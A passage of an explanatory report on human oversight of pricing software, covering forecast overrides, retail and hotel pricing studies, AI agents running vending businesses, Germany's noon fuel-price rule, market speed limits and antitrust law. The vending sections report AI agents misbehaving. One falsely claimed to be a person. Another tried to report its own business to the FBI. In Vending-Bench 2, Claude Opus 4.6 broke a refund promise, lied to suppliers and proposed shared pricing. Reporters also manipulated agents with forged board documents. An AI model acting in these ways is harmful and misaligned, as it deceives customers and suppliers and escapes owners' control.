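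Growing products again benefited most. The merchants' changes cut the average squared error of forecasts for these products by about 60% and barely changed the accuracy of forecasts for established ones. However, only 521 products were in the growth stage.

The 10% of products that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for 66% of the net gain in profit. The top 30% accounted for about 107%, because changes to some low-earning products reduced profits. The merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, regardless of how much the products earned. The chain could have identified the top 30% in advance and asked for reviews of only those.

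### How an adjustment can add errors

Even a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. Suppose the software's forecast is always off by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half. Its average squared error is 100. A merchant then moves every forecast by 10 units. Moving it in the right direction removes the error, but moving it in the wrong direction doubles the error to 20, which gives a squared error of 400. The merchant has to be right 75% of the time to match the software's average squared error.

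Smaller changes are safer. If the merchant moves each forecast by only five units, they need to be right just 62.5% of the time to break even.

Kesavan and colleagues give the general condition. If ε is the software's error and η is the person's change, the variance of the new error is

σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The person reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½σ²(η), which means the changes must offset the software's errors by enough to outweigh the variance they add. At the spare-parts chain, the changes added a variance of about 2,361, but their covariance with the software's errors was about −2,065, so overall they reduced the variance by about 1,770.

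### Can software tell a good override from a bad one?

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets prices by default, and managers can override it to offer a bigger discount. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested these overrides by blocking them for randomly chosen groups of products. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

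The managers follow fashion trends that are hard to put into a database. But they set the same discount in every country, while the software sets a separate one for each. If a coat sells well in Sweden and badly in Italy, a manager who cuts its price by 40% everywhere loses profit in Sweden.

Before the experiments, the researchers ranked overrides by comparing the company's forecast of the profit margin at the manager's price with its forecast at the software's price. Their pilot covered about 33,000 products for 15 days and blocked only overrides from the lower half of the ranking. Prices rose by about 30%, sales fell by 65% and profit rose by 237%. Profit probably rose so much because these products were earning very little at the managers' prices.

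The main experiment blocked every override on about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the half of overrides ranked as better reduced profit. Blocking the half ranked as worse seemed to increase it, but that increase was not statistically significant.

A manager's price can do better than the software's in the company's own forecasts, partly because the software has hard limits, such as a maximum price change per week, that a manager can exceed. Huelden and colleagues think this helps explain why some overrides were so profitable. Zalando could therefore check managers' prices against its forecasts and rely on managers to decide when the software's limits are too tight.

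Two weeks is a short trial for clothes, though. Managers often discount a product because they have too much of it left, and blocking the discount may raise profit now but leave the company with coats it can't sell in spring.

### Why Zara's managers rejected good advice

In 2008, the fashion chain Zara tested software that recommends clearance prices. In a controlled experiment in all its Belgian and Irish stores, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6%, according to Caro and Gallien (2011), who designed it with Zara's pricing team. Zara then introduced the software in other countries but let its managers there make the final decision, and they often ignored the software's recommendations.

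*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined about 374,000 pricing decisions from seven Zara clearance campaigns between 2010 and 2013. In the first campaign, managers followed the software's recommendation 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% of the time in franchise countries. When they didn't follow it, they usually set a lower price. The median cut the software recommended was zero, but the median cut managers chose was about 20%.

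The managers' pay depended on revenue, but for years their weekly reports had shown how much stock was left and how long it would take to sell. A manager who tries to clear the shelves will often cut prices too far. Suppose a store has 100 coats left and would sell 70 at €40, or all 100 at €25. The higher price brings in €2,800 and leaves 30 coats unsold, while the lower one brings in only €2,500. The longer a product would take to sell out, the more likely managers were to reject the software's price.

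When there were more prices to set, managers in countries with Zara-owned stores rejected the advice more often and tended to go back to merging price categories. Franchise managers rejected it slightly less often, perhaps because they were glad to hand over the work.

Zara responded by changing what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added the revenue measure that the software was trying to maximise, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own result from the same week a year earlier, so that managers had something to compare the number with. Franchise managers then followed the software's advice about 9.5 percentage points more often. The rate rose by 15 points among the quarter of managers who had followed the advice least and fell slightly among the quarter who had followed it most. Zara made each change for all managers at once, so the estimated effect comes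 from comparing franchises with Zara-owned stores, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that revenue was lower for managers who deviated more often from the recommendations. That alone doesn't prove that deviating was a mistake, because managers in difficult markets might both deviate more and earn less. The 2008 experiment is better evidence that the recommendations were good.

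### Hotel managers who rarely change the price

A manager can also lose money by reviewing prices too rarely. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) analysed about 14 months of room prices at nine hotels. The software changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, but managers changed the price only about every 35 days. Most of the hotels were small family businesses, and the managers had plenty of other work.

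When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by at least 10%. Accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in.

The economists argue that this slowness gives the software's supplier a reason to exaggerate. If a room costs €100 and the best price is €110, a busy manager may not bother to change it. The economists estimate that recommended changes are about 1.2 times as large as they should be, so the software would recommend €112. That may persuade the manager to act, but a manager who copies it will charge €2 too much.

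This evidence is indirect because the economists couldn't inspect the algorithm. They inferred the exaggeration partly because managers who set their own prices moved them only about 72% as far as the software recommended. Some of those managers may simply have been cautious.

In the economists' model, the managers' pricing reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set every price would have reduced those losses by 4–36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would have come from changing prices more often. No hotel tried full automation, and a fully automatic system would miss things only the manager knows, such as the chef being on leave.

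### Copying the salesperson's judgement

Software can also use a person's judgement without waiting for them to review each decision. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) trained a model of each salesperson at a firm that sells aluminium to other businesses, using that person's past sales. In a field experiment, salespeople saw the price from their own model, and profits increased.

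Salespeople could learn from a model that copied their own pricing decisions, even though it had less information about the customer, because it was more consistent than they were. A salesperson who normally adds 20% to the cost might add only 14% after losing a big order that morning, but the model would still recommend 20%.

According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, automation works best for common orders from repeat customers, while people add more value on complex orders and with new customers. There, as with new car parts, the software has fewer similar cases to learn from.

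*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* supports the broader idea of building human judgement into the software. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, an algorithm that learned how much weight to give human forecasts was more accurate than the usual method of letting people adjust an algorithm's finished forecast.

### Too little trust and too much

People sometimes reject a model's good advice because they have seen the model make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict how well MBA students would do, then to choose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. Most participants who hadn't seen the model's results chose the model, but those who had seen it make some wrong predictions were much less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

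Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite later research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its output slightly. A firm might therefore let people make only small changes, which also do less damage than large ones when they are wrong.

The opposite error is to accept bad advice because the system is usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automatic aid that told them when to act, and all of them knew that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The Citigroup trader who dismissed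 711 warnings with one click also seems to have stopped checking.

The share of recommendations that people accept doesn't show whether they are accepting bad ones or rejecting good ones. Hotel managers who copy 84% of recommended prices may be recognising good advice or approving it without thinking. A firm could find out which by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and recording how often reviewers catch them before they take effect.

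### Are people and AI better together?

On average, people working with AI do worse than whichever of the two is better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They still do better than people without AI. These findings come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments.

Adding a person usually reduced accuracy when the AI was the more accurate of the two, but the combination tended to beat both when the person was more accurate. A reviewer can make the result worse even while catching most of the software's mistakes. Suppose software sets 90 of 100 prices correctly, and a reviewer fixes six of the ten bad prices but spoils nine of the good ones. That leaves 87 correct.

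The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better partner when making decisions, but seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image. The second finding is less certain because only about a tenth of the results involved creative tasks.

The meta-analysis is a limited guide to commercial review. It covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used AI older than today's language models. The results varied widely, and many came from short tasks with no real money at stake. The experiments also measured average performance, but a reviewer who slightly lowers average profit may still be worth having if they prevent one enormous loss. Short experiments are unlikely to include such a loss.

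Newer experiments with language models show a similar pattern, though some of the clearest come from medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those with just their usual resources (76% versus 74%), even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite error by giving some doctors language-model advice with deliberate mistakes in half of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no deliberate mistakes. Both groups had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

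These experiments used models that are now out of date, and diagnosing a patient is quite different from setting a retail price. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, a reviewer with the same information as the model will find it harder to improve its decisions as models get better. A reviewer will still have an advantage when they have information the model lacks, such as that a shipment is late or a customer is about to leave.

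### An AI agent with its own shop

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a language-model agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month without close human review. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, found suppliers, chose stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves, but nobody had to approve each price.

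The business's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The biggest drop came after the agent bought metal cubes, which one employee had requested as a joke. It then sold them for less than it had paid. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into giving discounts, and it told some of them to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At one point it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie.

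A minimum margin would have prevented some of these losses, but only if the agent or its software had access to each item's cost. Anthropic added this kind of structure in a second phase, which it described in December 2025. The agent used newer Claude models and had better records of its stock, costs and customers. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

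Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic concluded that the required checks had helped more than the supervisor. The two agents ran on the same model, which may be why the supervisor was too generous in similar ways.

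Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures over the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. People still had to catch some serious mistakes. The agent was ready to sign a fixed-price contract for future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. It also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

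The agent did worse with customers who were determined to exploit it. In late 2025, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. After a supervising agent was added, they used forged documents to convince both agents that the company's board had taken away the supervisor's powers. The business lost hundreds of dollars. Few customers would go to such lengths, but a shop open to the public has to be able to handle those who do.

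### A year of sales with nobody watching

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulated vending business, where it can run many models under the same conditions. In its original test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered goods by email, set prices and collected the money without human supervision.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied a lot, and its worst run ended below the starting $500. Agents often failed after a small mistake, such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A person who checked the account daily would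 probably have noticed that something was wrong.

A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customer complaints. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,478 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018 in February 2026. Both results were far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

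Some of the extra profit came from behaviour that a real owner might be held responsible for. Andon Labs had told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, and gave suppliers false information to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it proposed that they all charge the same prices. These tactics made the accounts look better, so an owner who checked only the bank balance would have had no reason to intervene. To catch them, someone would have to read a sample of the agent's messages and compare the refunds it promised with those it paid.

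## Does slowing the systems down help?

Slowing software down can help in financial markets, but Germany's limit on petrol price rises has not clearly made petrol cheaper and may have made it more expensive. A speed limit is attractive because a regulator or an exchange can bind every system in the market with one rule, without anyone having to review individual decisions. But firms adapt to the rule, and sometimes they profit from doing so.

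### Germany's noon rule

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Stations must report each change within five minutes, and breaches can bring fines of up to €100,000, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. The governing parties proposed the rule after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. The Bundestag's *Maßnahmenpaket gegen den Preisanstieg bei Kraftstoffen erörtert* (2026) records that a supporter called it the "Austrian model" in the first debate.

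Under the rule, a pricing engine can still calculate a new price every minute, but between the daily times when increases are allowed, it can only lower the price. If the price turns out at 12:05 to be too low, the engine has to wait 23 hours and 55 minutes to raise it.

The government's first evaluation, in June, was positive. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung sieht Erfolg der 12-Uhr-Regel für Tankstellenpreise* reports that the government stressed the fall from about 20 price changes a day to six or seven, and argued that steadier prices made comparison services more useful. But allowing only one price rise a day was almost bound to reduce the number of changes, and that reduction doesn't show whether drivers paid less. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* concluded from the same evaluation that they probably didn't.

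### What happened to petrol margins

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) is a study by Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim and DICE, a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf. They compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the 14 days before the rule with those in the 14 days after. They measured wholesale cost as the three-day average of prices in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region. They then tested whether margins jumped away from their earlier trend on 1 April, allowing for differences between stations, weekdays and holidays.

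Petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre, or about €3 on a 50-litre tank before VAT. The estimate for diesel was 2–3 cents and not statistically significant. With all the controls included, the standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 3 to 8 cents for petrol and −3 to 7 cents for diesel, so the rule could have raised diesel margins just as much.

The rule did make prices easier to follow. Before it, they rose sharply and fell back seven or eight times a day. Afterwards they peaked once a day, between noon and 4 p.m., and were lowest from about 7 a.m. to noon. The change in petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at midnight, and about 4 cents higher at noon. If the midnight change was close to the daily average, even the 7 a.m. margin was about a cent higher than before the rule.

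The rise was largest at small and independent stations, and about 0.8 cents smaller at the big chains. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* quotes one of the economists, Justus Haucap, as suggesting that big companies held back because competition authorities watch them more closely. The regional results are less clear, because the study's introduction calls the effect weaker or absent in eastern Germany, but its regressions put the rise in petrol margins there 0.7 to 0.9 cents higher than in the west.

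The study has no control group, because the rule took effect throughout Germany on the same day. Anything else that changed margins around 1 April could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the rule. The war had begun only a month earlier, wholesale prices were volatile, and Easter fell in the first week. Slow pass-through of wholesale costs could also distort the measured margins. The three-day average allows for a short lag, whereas Britain's competition authority assumes two weeks. If changes in wholesale prices reach a station late, its margin will look too low just after they rise and too high just after they fall.

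The effect also eased within the two weeks, peaking at about 8 cents in the first week and settling at slightly under 6. Part of the early jump may therefore have come from Easter traffic or from stations testing high prices. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the rest lasted.

The margins are also calculated from posted prices rather than the prices drivers paid. If many drivers moved their purchases to the morning, the average price they paid would have risen by less than the average posted price. Hourly sales data would show whether this happened, but the public database contains only prices.

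### Why a limit on rises can push prices up

A station that can't raise its price later has a reason to start high. Suppose fuel costs a station 70 cents a litre at noon and it wants a 10-cent margin, but its cost might jump to 78 cents in the afternoon. Without the rule, it would charge 80 cents before tax and raise the price only if the cost rose. Under the rule, charging 80 could leave it with a 2-cent margin until the next day. If it instead charges 84 and the cost doesn't change, it can cut the price at two o'clock, having lost only some early-afternoon customers.

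Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, models this incentive. Because sellers can't reverse a cut, they start high and lower prices gradually, and under some conditions the average price is higher than it would be with free pricing. The ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, says oil companies do add such a risk surcharge, the Rhein-Zeitung reports. The club infers this from prices, since it could not observe the companies' software.

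The rule may also weaken competition by making price wars longer, which discourages stations from cutting prices. Suppose both stations in the two-station market set the joint-profit margin of 15 cents at noon. At 1 p.m. one cuts its margin to 11.25 cents and gains about €2.34 before the other responds an hour later. If both then drop to the competitive margin of 10 cents, neither can raise its price until noon the next day, and each loses about €46 over those 22 hours. Without the rule, one of them could try to end the price war that evening by raising its price.

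The threat disappears near the end of the pricing day. A station that cuts at 11 a.m. keeps its €2.34 because both prices reset before the rival responds. Each station then has a reason to cut slightly earlier than the other, which would spread the cuts back through the morning, much as in the German data. If stations kept doing this, the cuts would eventually move back to just after noon and no high prices would remain, but the higher margins suggest that hasn't happened. Drivers who wait for the cheap hours could also produce the daily pattern without tacit collusion.

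### A deadline that the clocks miss

Many firms can't time the noon change precisely. The Rhein-Zeitung reports that 132 firms with more than 850 stations answered a survey by bft, the association of independent stations. Only 45.5% of the firms could raise prices automatically at exactly noon at every site, and almost two-thirds reported that the clocks in their systems showed different times. The association wants to abolish the rule, and only about a quarter of its members answered, so the true share may be different.

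The official records also suggest that timing is the main problem. Authorities in Schleswig-Holstein received reports of 28,000 suspicious price changes between April and August, and 25,923 of them (93%) fell between 11:30 and 12:30, according to *Noch keine Verfahren wegen 12-Uhr-Regel im Norden*. By November the state had not started proceedings over any, because it first wanted to find out whether the firms were at fault. Hamburg had opened 27 cases against four companies that set prices for stations. A Bundeskartellamt spokesman told MOPO's *Spritpreis-Tricks an Hamburger Tankstellen?* that changes to till systems might explain some deviations.

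The other 2,077 changes in Schleswig-Holstein are harder to explain by an inaccurate clock. Authorities could start with those, since raising prices at six in the evening gives a station an advantage it would hardly get from raising them at 12:02.

### The rule loses support

By September, several state governments wanted to end the rule. Schleswig-Holstein brought a motion to abolish it to the Bundesrat, which represents the states, for the session on 25 September. The state's transport minister said stations were using the noon price jump as a buffer for the rest of the day, onvista's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports. Bavaria's economics minister called the experiment a failure, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Aiwanger*.

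The ADAC also wanted the rule abolished. It found that the gap between a day's highest and lowest diesel prices had reached 17 cents a litre in September, more than before the rule. A wider gap is bad for drivers who have to refuel at noon on a long journey but good for those who can wait until morning. Haucap said at the same event that some stations had changed their opening hours because night-time sales no longer earned such large margins.

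Haucap wrote a short study of fuel regulation for that event. According to the ADAC's *Maßnahmen zur Entlastung weiterentwickeln*, Haucap concluded that state intervention can affect prices for a while but doesn't automatically lower them for good.

The rule was still in force in December. The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reports that by then most participants at an economics ministry meeting with interested groups had asked for its abolition. The law requires an official evaluation after one year, but the rule's effect will be difficult to isolate because pump prices also moved with fuel tax, which the government cut by about 17 cents a litre in May and June and again from October to December.

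In December the cabinet also approved a maximum fuel price and wanted to introduce it in January 2027 if parliament agreed. The formula adds a fixed margin and VAT to recent wholesale prices. Henrich reports in *Spritpreisdeckel kommt* that the margin for standard petrol is 15.3 cents a litre, and cites an estimate that drivers would save €10–15 a year.

A cap limits how high the noon jump can go, but stations could respond by cutting prices more slowly afterwards. Tomaso Duso, who chairs the government's advisory Monopolies Commission, made this point in cash.ch's *Deutschland beschliesst Spritpreisdeckel ab Januar*. The ADAC also worries that the cap could become the price every station aims for.

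### What Austria and Western Australia found

Austria has allowed fuel stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, since 2011, and the evidence on the rule's effects is inconclusive. Jung and colleagues cite two empirical studies that found no clear effect on average prices, and a theoretical one by Obradovits (2014) in which the rule can harm consumers. Unlike Germany, Austria also publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, which gives stations a reason to price low enough to be listed. In March 2026 it tightened the rule to allow rises only at noon on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, according to Kurier's *"Abzocke": Deutsche Regierung geht in Tankstellen-Streit auf Konzerne los*.

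Western Australia limits price cuts as well as rises. Under its FuelWatch scheme, which began in 2001, each station reports the next day's price by 2 p.m. and must charge it for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Fast software gives stations no advantage there, because they can't respond to a rival on the same day. The rule should encourage price cuts, because a station that undercuts its rivals keeps the extra customers for a whole day.

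In 2007 Australia's competition authority estimated that the scheme had lowered margins in Perth by about 1.9 cents a litre, though the estimate was controversial. But *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019), a study of 15 years of Perth's station prices, found that from about 2009 BP led the other chains towards a shared routine in which prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by two cents a day. The change took about three years, and retail margins rose.

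The price-setting rule was the same before and after this change, so it can't have caused the change by itself. But limiting how quickly the chains could change prices didn't prevent it either. The chains had time to experiment, and a public record of every price made it easy for them to check whether rivals were following.

### Pausing a falling market

The most familiar speed limit in trading is the circuit breaker, which stops trading for a set time after a large price move. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. After the crash of May 2010, regulators added a rule that stops trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds.

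A pause can break a feedback loop. An algorithm that sells in proportion to trading volume has nothing to respond to when volume is zero, and forced sales after one price fall can't immediately cause another. People also get time to find out what has happened and decide whether to buy. Prices steadied in 2010 after the futures exchange's automatic five-second pause, but that is only one case. The 7% breaker also stopped trading on four days in March 2020, but nobody knows how far shares would have fallen without it.

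A badly chosen threshold for halting trading can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market hit the 5% threshold, reopened and was down 7% within minutes, probably because investors rushed to sell while they still could. The regulator then suspended the system. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows in a model how a nearby threshold can make investors sell sooner, which makes a halt more likely.

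Halts in individual securities can also cause confusion in related ones. On 24 August 2015, American shares and exchange-traded funds had nearly 1,300 trading halts. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can't do this reliably when some of those shares have stopped trading.

### A delay of 350 microseconds

A speed bump slows every order a little instead of occasionally stopping the market. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This delay is more than four times the average winning lead in the London speed races.

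IEX's delay protects orders that the exchange itself reprices. Suppose an investor has told IEX to keep a buy order at the midpoint between the market's best bid and ask. When prices fall on other exchanges, IEX receives the new prices without the delay and lowers the order's price. A fast trader who tries to sell at the old price is delayed and arrives too late. The delay doesn't change who wins a race between two traders, because both have to wait.

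The SEC economist Edwin Hu found no sign that overall trading costs rose after IEX became a full exchange in 2016, despite fears that its delay would disrupt the rest of the market. The evidence is more mixed for delays that apply to only some orders. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds, while letting market makers change their quotes at once. One group of economists found that this protected Alpha's market makers but raised costs elsewhere. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found no effect on market-wide trading costs.

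### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price.

One study examined brief gaps between the price of a Chicago futures contract and that of a New York fund that follows the same share index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Firms had spent heavily on speed to compete to exploit these gaps, but the profit from each one barely changed.

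A batch auction reduces the value of speed in two ways. A firm that is 79 microseconds faster benefits only if news arrives in the last 79 microseconds of the interval, which is about one time in 1,270. Fast traders also have to compete on price. In the earlier example of a stale quote, the fastest buyer paid £100.03 for shares worth £100.05. In an auction, four buyers who each want the 100 shares will bid the price up to £100.05, so the market maker loses nothing.

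The evidence for replacing continuous trading with auctions is mostly indirect. Aquilina and colleagues calculated investors' savings from race data, not from an exchange that had switched. Some European exchanges run short periodic auctions, but alongside continuous trading, so the races continue there. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange did the reverse, replacing auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to adopt a design that makes speed worthless.

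### Why petrol is different

Western Australia's petrol scheme resembles a daily batch auction in that every station submits a price without seeing its rivals' prices for the same day. But in a share auction, one price applies to everyone, and a buyer who bids too little gets no shares. In Perth, each station charges its own price, then sees everyone else's and faces the same few rivals again the next day. A chain can therefore give up some sales on Thursday to show its rivals a higher price, and earn the money back if they raise their prices too.

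A circuit breaker or batch auction also limits traders in both directions, but Germany's noon rule limits only price increases, so a price that is too low is much costlier to correct than one that is too high. A regulator could remove that bias by limiting cuts too, as Western Australia does, but drivers would then wait longer for lower wholesale costs to reach the pump.

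## Who is liable for what the software decides?

A firm is generally responsible for the prices its software sets, just as if an employee had set them. But a high price is not usually illegal in itself. Competition law mainly prohibits rivals from agreeing or cooperating to keep prices high. Two petrol stations may therefore break the law if they share data through one supplier, but might not if they reach the same price with separate software.

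### Four ways to reach the same price

Suppose both stations in the two-station market charge the joint-profit margin of 15 cents. The owners' legal position depends on how they got there.

| How the stations reach 15 cents | Likely position in the US and EU |
|---|---|
| The owners agree on the price and program it into their software | Illegal |
| Both give confidential sales data to one supplier, whose software uses it to recommend 15 cents | Possibly illegal, depending on what the owners knew and agreed to |
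| Both use the same supplier's software, but each copy uses only its own station's data and public prices | Probably legal without other evidence of an agreement |
| Each uses separate software, which learns to respond to the other's price cuts | Probably legal |

In a British case from 2016, an example of the first situation, the software only carried out an ordinary price-fixing agreement. Two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their repricing software accordingly. The CMA fined Trod £163,371, while GB eye avoided a fine by reporting the cartel, according to a law firm's survey of such cases on Mondaq.

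The law has a gap in the last situation. Two Q-learning programs can learn to punish each other's price cuts without their owners ever discussing prices or expecting this to happen, but the main US federal ban on price-fixing, in the Sherman Act, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, but it allows a firm to adapt to what it sees its rivals doing. In comments to Canada's Competition Bureau, the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), an American think tank, argued that algorithmic pricing cases in Canada still need proof of "a meeting of the minds".

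Brokers have a stricter legal duty to control their software than fuel retailers do. American brokers must have working limits on what they send to the market, so the SEC could penalise Knight Capital without showing that anyone intended the faulty orders. Fuel retailers have no comparable duty to test whether their pricing software colludes.

### Why a rival's sales figures matter

The two-station market shows why the legal disputes are mostly about confidential data, even though petrol prices are on public display. An owner can work out the best reply to a rival's price from the station's own sales records and the rival's sign. To work out the joint-profit price, the owner also needs to know how many litres the rival gains when the owner's price goes up. Only the rival's sales figures show this, unless the owner assumes that the two stations are alike. A supplier with both stations' records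 can calculate it easily.

Competition lawyers call this arrangement "hub and spoke". Legal 500's *Fuelling Scrutiny* (2026) describes the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Communication among the customers forms a "rim" that could lead to an explicit agreement. The rim is usually the hardest part to prove, because each firm may have signed a contract only with the supplier.

### The travel agents who didn't object

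In the Eturas case, Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that an agency that knew about the message and did nothing could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. Besides proof that the message was sent, the court required evidence that the agency knew, or must have known, what the message said. The survey on Mondaq wrongly suggests that sending it was enough. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly objecting, reporting the cap to the authorities or regularly giving larger discounts. The option to exceed the cap did not protect an agency that never used it.

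### The Las Vegas hotels

American courts have been more tolerant of shared software that does not pool confidential data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed Cendyn's software for recommending room prices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the guests in August 2025.

By then, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, and argued instead that each hotel's licence from Cendyn restrained competition. The court disagreed because the licences did not require the hotels to follow the recommendations or to share confidential information with each other. Under the ruling, rivals may buy the same pricing advice, even if prices rise afterwards. The ruling leaves open what would happen if the software combined rivals' confidential data.

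### Landlords who shared their rents

In December 2024, a federal court refused to dismiss a case against Yardi, which makes rent-setting software, and several property managers. The defendants argued that each manager had independently chosen the software and set its own rents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Latest Ruling Relating to Pricing Software Highlights Antitrust Risks*, the court found the tenants' allegations sufficient to support an agreement among the landlords to give Yardi commercially sensitive information, use its software and implement its recommendations. The court had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

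The US Justice Department sued Yardi's competitor RealPage in 2024. It accused RealPage of collecting non-public information from competing landlords and using the combined data to recommend rents, according to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*. Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but the department alleged that RealPage made refusing harder than accepting, because staff who refused had to justify it and might face pressure from a RealPage adviser.

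RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. It agreed to stop using competing landlords' current non-public data to recommend rents, but it may still train its models on such data that is at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that limited rent cuts and to accept an outside monitor. Popular Information calls these reforms modest and reports that ten states are continuing their own case. Skadden's *Weighing the Cost* (2026) reports that some defendants in the private lawsuits have paid millions of dollars to settle.

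### California's new law

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". The definition does not require the data to be confidential, so it could cover software that uses only the prices posted on rivals' signs.

The law forbids using such software as part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade, but does not ban its use outright. It separately forbids coercing someone into adopting the price the software recommends. A supplier that threatened to cut off stations for rejecting too many recommendations might break the second rule. Two stations whose separate programs learned to keep prices high would probably break neither rule.

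AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. This may not help plaintiffs in federal courts, which apply their own rules on what a complaint must contain.

### The lawsuits against Kalibrate

On 22 June 2026, California drivers sued the fuel-pricing supplier Kalibrate and retailers including BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Circle K, Walmart and Albertsons under the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law (Stempel, *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart sued for allegedly using AI*). The retailers run more than 1,700 stations in California, according to *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026).

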